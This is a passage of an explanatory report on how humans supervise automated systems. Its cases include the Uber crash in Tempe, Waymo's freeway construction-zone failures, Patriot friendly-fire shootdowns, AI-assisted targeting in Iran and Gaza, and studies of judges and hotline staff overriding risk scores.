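Vasquez could have noticed Herzberg without an alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The streetlights lit the road much better than the car's video suggests. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that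 she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no such activity.

### What Uber had removed or left out

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research organisation's test with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended in either no collision or a much slower one.

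Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and occasionally look away to use the tablet, without a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

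Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Drivers can become less attentive after repeated trips on which the software performs well, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This fits Bainbridge's argument about monitoring.

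Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its drivers with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Yet the software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, so the company was relying on its drivers to respond to them.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, each car again carried two employees, a change that required no new engineering. A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The new software kept a record of an object's earlier positions even if its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

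### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault.

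In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the crash found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator bears the moral and legal consequences of a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

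The term fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time, and she spent much of the trip looking away from the road. But working alone was not her choice, and she did not switch off the Volvo's automatic braking or design the software that ignored jaywalkers. Uber also faced consequences, since Arizona suspended its testing and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

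In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, switched on. While he looked for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

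In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The Florida and Tempe outcomes differ partly because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court decides whether each defendant committed a crime. Uber also settled, so no civil jury weighed its conduct against Vasquez's. Even so, the Florida verdict shows that a driver's obvious inattention does not always excuse the manufacturer. The NTSB had already identified inattention and overreliance on automation as causes of crashes involving Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

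### Why a low disengagement count can mislead

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test automated cars to report their disengagements each year. Under its testing rules, a disengagement occurred when the automated mode was switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Journalists and companies often ranked competitors by miles per disengagement.

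Someone has to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Uber's tablet, for example, offered drivers two labels: "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" for a non-hazardous takeover, usually after the software behaved oddly. A cautious driver and a relaxed one could produce different records with the same car. The choice of roads also affects the record, because a car on an empty suburban street has fewer chances to fail than one in a city centre.

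A low disengagement count can also result from poor supervision. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and it makes 10 dangerous errors in each company's cars. The first company's drivers catch nine of them and take over another 11 times as a precaution. The second company's drivers are distracted and catch only three. If both companies report every takeover, the first has 20 disengagements and the second has three. The second company looks almost seven times better, although its drivers missed seven dangerous errors and the first company's drivers missed one.

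A count also does not show whether a takeover came in time. On her last trip, Vasquez took control after a routine alert and again 0.02 seconds before the impact. Crash records and reports of errors that drivers failed to correct would help show this. The annual reports covered only testing, so they left out the driverless rides that companies sold to the public under a separate permit.

### Help from a distance

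A company that runs cars without drivers has to decide how much control to give its remote staff. Waymo says its staff can see the car's camera images and a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. They answer questions and can suggest a path, but the software continues to drive and does not have to follow the suggestion. Tesla has said its remote staff can drive a robotaxi at low speed as a last resort.

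In 2023 Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city traffic, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. If each request occupies one assistant, 70 assistants can help at most 2.3% of the fleet at once. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

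These ratios are possible because the cars need help only occasionally. But a car that sends a request for help only when its software detects a problem will not send one when the software misses the problem. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 is an example.

Waymo described 13 such cases in a filing with the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 in May, said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026)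 that his car went through the cones and "then sped up straight away".

Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. The filing also mentions changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway construction zone. Waymo did not specify what remote staff could now do, but the wording suggests that they previously had fewer options and that they would start helping only after a car had entered the zone.

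The problem returned in the autumn. A recall notice cited in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) lists at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A police officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

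The DMV and Waymo statements quoted by the Associated Press do not mention remote staff, so it is unclear whether anyone was watching the cars' cameras, received a request or tried to stop the cars. Even a prompt response could have come too late to keep a car out of the closure. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 900 feet in the 10 seconds that a remote worker might need to open the video and understand it. Someone watching could still have helped the car stop safely before it reached workers or equipment, if the system allowed it.

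On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept operating on city streets. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A fleet with a good average record can still have a serious weakness in one situation, especially when many cars run the same software, since seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake at a lane closure on the same day.

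Before Waymo's driverless cars return to freeways, the DMV wants the company to prove that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake when they see traffic cones.

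## Soldiers reviewing targets proposed by machines

The crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, works from a radar display. It can check the computer only against other electronic signals and reports from other units, whereas a test driver can check a car's software by looking through the windscreen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

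### How Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects in the air. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of an interception, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

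The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on March 23, 2003, when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that the missile was coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

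The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a radio signal called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a hostile missile, so the crew learned almost nothing new from this check.

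The crew also lacked information that might have helped them identify the Tornado. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

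The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so waiting might have been enough. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile may kill a crew that waits. The crew fired, and the board found that they had followed the rules of engagement.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered launchers to standby so that somebody would take a second look before a battery fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode, so the second look depended on the tactical director at a battalion command post remembering which mode the batteries were in. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The first available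 launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and because there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a somewhat different official account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. If the operators were all looking at the same false track, their agreement did little to confirm the computer's classification.

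An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and a product of hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this officer better than it does the driver in Tempe, who was looking away from the road.

### What the crews had learned to trust

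Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully correct the problem and that operator training never covered it. Many users still believed that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" rather than judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at tracking other air traffic.

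The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same combination in process plants twenty years earlier.

Enemy missiles were much rarer than friendly aircraft, which made the problem worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the system made one serious mistake per million, it would produce two false targets alongside the nine real ones. Friendly aircraft would then be the target in 18% of engagements, which was the actual proportion for US units. A crew can therefore be right that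 the computer almost never misclassifies an aircraft and still face a substantial chance that the target on the screen is friendly.

The automation did well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage. The board nevertheless recommended giving operators more control, though ballistic missiles leave them little time to use it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this procedure too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

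The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications, but did not make the training much longer. Hawley argues that if a crew lacks the training to supervise an automated system, the system is fully automatic in practice.

### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 campaign against Iran, helps planners decide what to attack. It works further from the moment of firing than Patriot, whose computer classifies objects already in flight. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that the current version, made by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. It can list possible targets by type, rank them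 by importance, and propose a unit, a direction of attack and weapons for each. After a strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Officers click on the screen to select a target and a proposed plan, so they approve an action before it happens. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, has promised to keep this arrangement. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

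*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, cites a Reuters report which found that Maven had supported almost all the US strikes.

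A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have spent longer on each, because many people can work at once and start days or years in advance. But careful review at this scale takes a lot of staff. If one person spends half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that US Central Command, which runs the campaign, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one.

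### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Iran's figure is at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March.

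President Trump initially blamed Iran without offering evidence. ProPublica noted that a video authenticated by the research group Bellingcat showed a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By mid-March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. As of November 26, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists.

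These accounts largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reported that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Others reviewed the site several times without updating its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is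 years late. Commanders can also request a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

The role of AI is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and described new technology as an unlikely cause. Klare wrote in May that AI's role was unclear, but cited a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes an October Bloomberg report whose sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it for attack that day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's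 recommendations too much.

Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, the site might have been attacked without Maven, since a planner working through the same records by hand could also have chosen it. To show that AI selected the school in a stronger sense, investigators would need evidence that Maven raised the site's priority, or that officers would have left it off the list or checked it more carefully without the recommendation. No published account provides such evidence. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

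### Bad records or empty review

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the failure was human. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that the Minab compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti suggests that more automation might have saved the school, because a simple internet search could have found it. Lawfare also blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than its use of AI. In an earlier case that didn't involve AI, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

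Critics of the campaign's speed say that review exists to catch bad records. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check the intelligence behind each target. Bloomberg's sources said that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Under such pressure, automation bias could make approval a formality. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from unquestioned assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing practice.

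The evidence for bad records is stronger than the evidence for rushed review, because reporters have traced the analyst's note and the outdated database entry in some detail. Reviewers were plausibly rushed during the campaign as a whole, but nobody has published how long they spent on Minab. Albergotti's account mostly describes what reviewers usually do, so it does not settle the question. The two explanations are compatible. An outdated entry can survive for years because nobody has time to question it, and a system that produces strike plans quickly gives reviewers fewer chances to notice the error.

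Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Whether this helps will depend on where the AI gets its information. Checking the target against recent satellite images or public maps could have flagged the school, but checking it against the same database would probably have confirmed the mistake.

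### Lavender and the Israeli army's denial

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is partly about what counts as review. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and allowed its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

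Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew that the armed groups' fighters were men, so this check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". This conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender did. But what they said about their own work could be true even if the systems were only tools, because an analyst with full authority to reject names may still approve nearly all of them after a glance. The officers spoke anonymously and described their own experience, which may not represent the whole army. Records of how long each review took and how many names analysts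 rejected would be better evidence than either account.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

Extra time helps a reviewer only if something can change during the wait or if there is something else to check. Waiting another minute might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have corrected itself. An extra hour would have done little to protect the school in Minab if reviewers had only the same outdated database to consult.

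In both cases, the people reviewing the target needed independent information to judge it correctly. The Patriot crew needed a source other than a missing IFF reply, and the reviewers in the United States needed recent images, the school's website or the analyst's note. The analyst who had noticed the changes in 2019 was not deciding on the strike, and the officers who could have refused it did not know about those changes.

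A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and permission alone is not enough. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but everything they had learned encouraged them to shoot. Hawley writes that US policy has long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and that in practice the requirement may mean little more than having someone sit at the console. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Staff who reject a proposed target need to know that nobody will penalise them for slowing a campaign down, especially if commanders measure success by the number of targets struck.

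### Drones that finish an attack alone

A person who steers an attack drone by radio can call off the attack until the last moment, as long as the link works. Because jamming can break the link, some drones are built to recognise a target with an onboard computer and complete the attack without further instructions. Once the link is gone, nobody can override them, even if a child walks into view or the software has mistaken a civilian car for a military one.

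*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reports on a Russian attack drone whose wreckage Ukrainian investigators had examined. They found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software, so they could see what the software was meant to look for. These parts show that the drone could recognise objects by itself, but not whether it had lost its radio link or whether a pilot could have intervened earlier in the flight.

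People have to exercise control over such weapons before the link fails. Those who launch a drone can limit where it may attack, what kinds of object it may target and how long it may search. Designers can also program it to abandon the attack when it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming. A military that adds autonomy to overcome jamming therefore has a strong incentive to leave out that safeguard.

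Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have long disagreed over whether rules should be legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted. In December 2025 the UN passed a resolution on military AI that encourages further discussion, but Chatham House considered a binding framework unlikely in the short term. Governments also have to settle how much human control any rules should require. Rules written only for weapons that attack without human approval might not apply to Maven, because an officer approves each target, even if the review is brief.

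## Judges and child-protection staff who overrule risk scores

Judges and child-protection hotline staff often override risk scores, but it is hard to find out whether they were right to do so. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether someone the police have just arrested can go free until the case ends. Many American judges see a score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime in the meantime. Some child-protection hotlines use similar scores to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Courts record both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can study overrides at bail hearings in far more detail than they can study the approval of military targets.

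### Why nobody can simply count a judge's mistakes

In a made-up example, a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80, 12 miss a court date or commit a new crime, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have recommended releasing 80 people: 70 of the same defendants, and 10 whom the judge detained. Nine of the 70 committed misconduct. Nobody knows what the other 10 would have done, because they were in jail. If all 10 had behaved well, the misconduct rate under the algorithm would have been 11%. If none had, it would have been 24%. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so the records cannot show whether following the algorithm would have led to less misconduct.

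Court records show what happens after release only for defendants whom judges released, a problem called selective labels. Evaluating the algorithm on those defendants alone assumes that detained defendants were no riskier than released ones with the same score, but a judge may have detained them because of information that the algorithm lacked. The missing outcomes can also distort an algorithm that engineers later train on these records.

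### How 62 judges compared with an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around the problem by using differences between judges. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommended detaining those with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

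A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate simply because they release few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

This requires an estimate of what the detained defendants would have done. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the people whom lenient judges released can show what strict judges' detainees might have done. The method has three steps:

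1. Take all defendants at or below a certain score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. Suppose that judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 12% of releases, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. The line reaches 14% at full release, which is the estimate for the whole group.
2. Repeat this for other score limits, to build a curve of the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. In the real data, the estimate was 13.8% if judges released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if they released everyone.
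3. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the curve at that judge's own release rate, allowing for chance variation.

Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only have used best and worst cases, as in the example of the 100 defendants. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

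On average, the judges in the study released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and 132 of those released committed misconduct. That number would have been about 122 if the judges had picked 830 people at random, and about 112 if they had followed the algorithm's ranking.

The result is unlikely to reflect other aims the judges might have had, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The estimates depend on extending the trend correctly to defendants whom no judge released. This matters less at low scores, where at least one judge generally released everyone.

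### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify them all reliably, so Angelova and colleagues put the judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in one group and the rest in another. The second group may include some judges who did not really beat the algorithm, but its overall misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the first group's was 3.5 points above. Judges who did poorly in the first half of their cases also tended to do poorly in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

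The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not clearly distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that this could be a coincidence.

The stronger and weaker judges responded in much the same way to the information the algorithm used, such as a defendant's age, criminal record and charges. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from this information alone. The two groups' predicted decisions led to nearly the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were worse. They infer that the difference came mainly from private information,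 which the stronger judges used well, while the weaker judges' use of it mostly added noise to their decisions.

This reasoning works by elimination, and "private information" here covers anything that influenced the judge but not the algorithm, relevant or not. Some of it appeared in the report that judges read before each hearing. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although this did predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often and required conditions such as drug treatment less often. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones placed more weight on mental health, addiction and money problems, and less on race.

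The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming events. In the four shifts after police arrested a released defendant for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the stricter decisions did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released.

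A court might therefore improve its decisions by letting only its best judges override the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify those judges from such noisy data. It could more easily add the useful facts to the algorithm, since many are already in the report.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that someone will report the child again and the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home. Staff see the higher score, or the highest for any child if the call concerns several. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the call, and a worker needs a supervisor's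 approval to close it without an investigation.

The county later discovered that a software fault had been turning some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so the tool could miss a family's earlier contact with the child-welfare system and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff saw and decided in 11,802 calls up to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required staff to investigate.

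Staff paid attention to the tool. Among calls that deserved a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. But they often overruled scores that were wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those scored too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into calls scored too low led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

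Staff also overrode many of the flags, even though this required approval. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. This is weak evidence that they recognised mistaken flags, because the same researchers counted only 41 such flags in a later analysis, too few to rule out chance.

For that analysis, a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), compared 12,680 calls from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from afterwards, allowing for the time of year, the worker and the type of allegation. Its investigation rates are generally higher than those in the 2020 paper, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. The score was exactly right in only 22% of the later calls, too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though the errors were often small. The tool also failed to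 display 1,958 of the 2,849 flags it should have shown.

The fault probably affected families with long records the most, because a false zero makes no difference to a family with no history. Calls with scores that were too low turned out to be riskier than other calls with the same correct score, so staff may have been responding to serious allegations without realising that the scores were wrong. Either way, they investigated despite the low scores.

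In the later paper, however, staff seemed more likely to investigate calls with mistaken flags than similar calls without a flag, and these investigations led to help for the family less often. Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias. The finding is compatible with the 2020 result, because mistaken flags could have influenced staff, but less strongly than correct flags did.

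Selective labels limit both papers. When staff closed a call, nobody investigated, so the researchers could not count the children whom staff wrongly left without help. The researchers also judged investigations by whether the county then offered services, which depends on the county's own decisions and does not directly measure harm.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different things. The judges were compared with an algorithm that worked as intended, while the hotline staff were dealing with a faulty one. Staff could have caught many errors caused by missing data and still made worse decisions than the correct score would have. People also have more errors to catch when a tool is faulty, which makes some mistaken overrides easier to justify.

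The hotline staff also had more to draw on than the judges. They had information from the call and could look up the family in county records, which still showed the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. Many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The judges usually decided before the hearing from a short report, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. Much of that report repeated facts the algorithm had already used. The hearing generally took less than five minutes.

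Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, suggest another possible reason. They found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If the Allegheny staff did the same, a fault that turned a high score into a middling one would have done little harm, because the staff would have decided on other grounds.

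Staff may also have had better opportunities than judges to learn from their decisions. Families often come to the hotline's attention again, and in the later analysis 16% of investigated calls led the county to reopen an earlier case. Defendants also return to court, but usually to a different judge, so a judge may never learn how a release turned out. A judge can't learn whether a detention was necessary, because the detained person had no chance to commit misconduct. Hotline staff have a similar problem with calls they close, unless someone reports the family again. This explanation is plausible, but neither hotline paper tested whether staff learned from outcomes.

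Public pressure seems to be a poor substitute for feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

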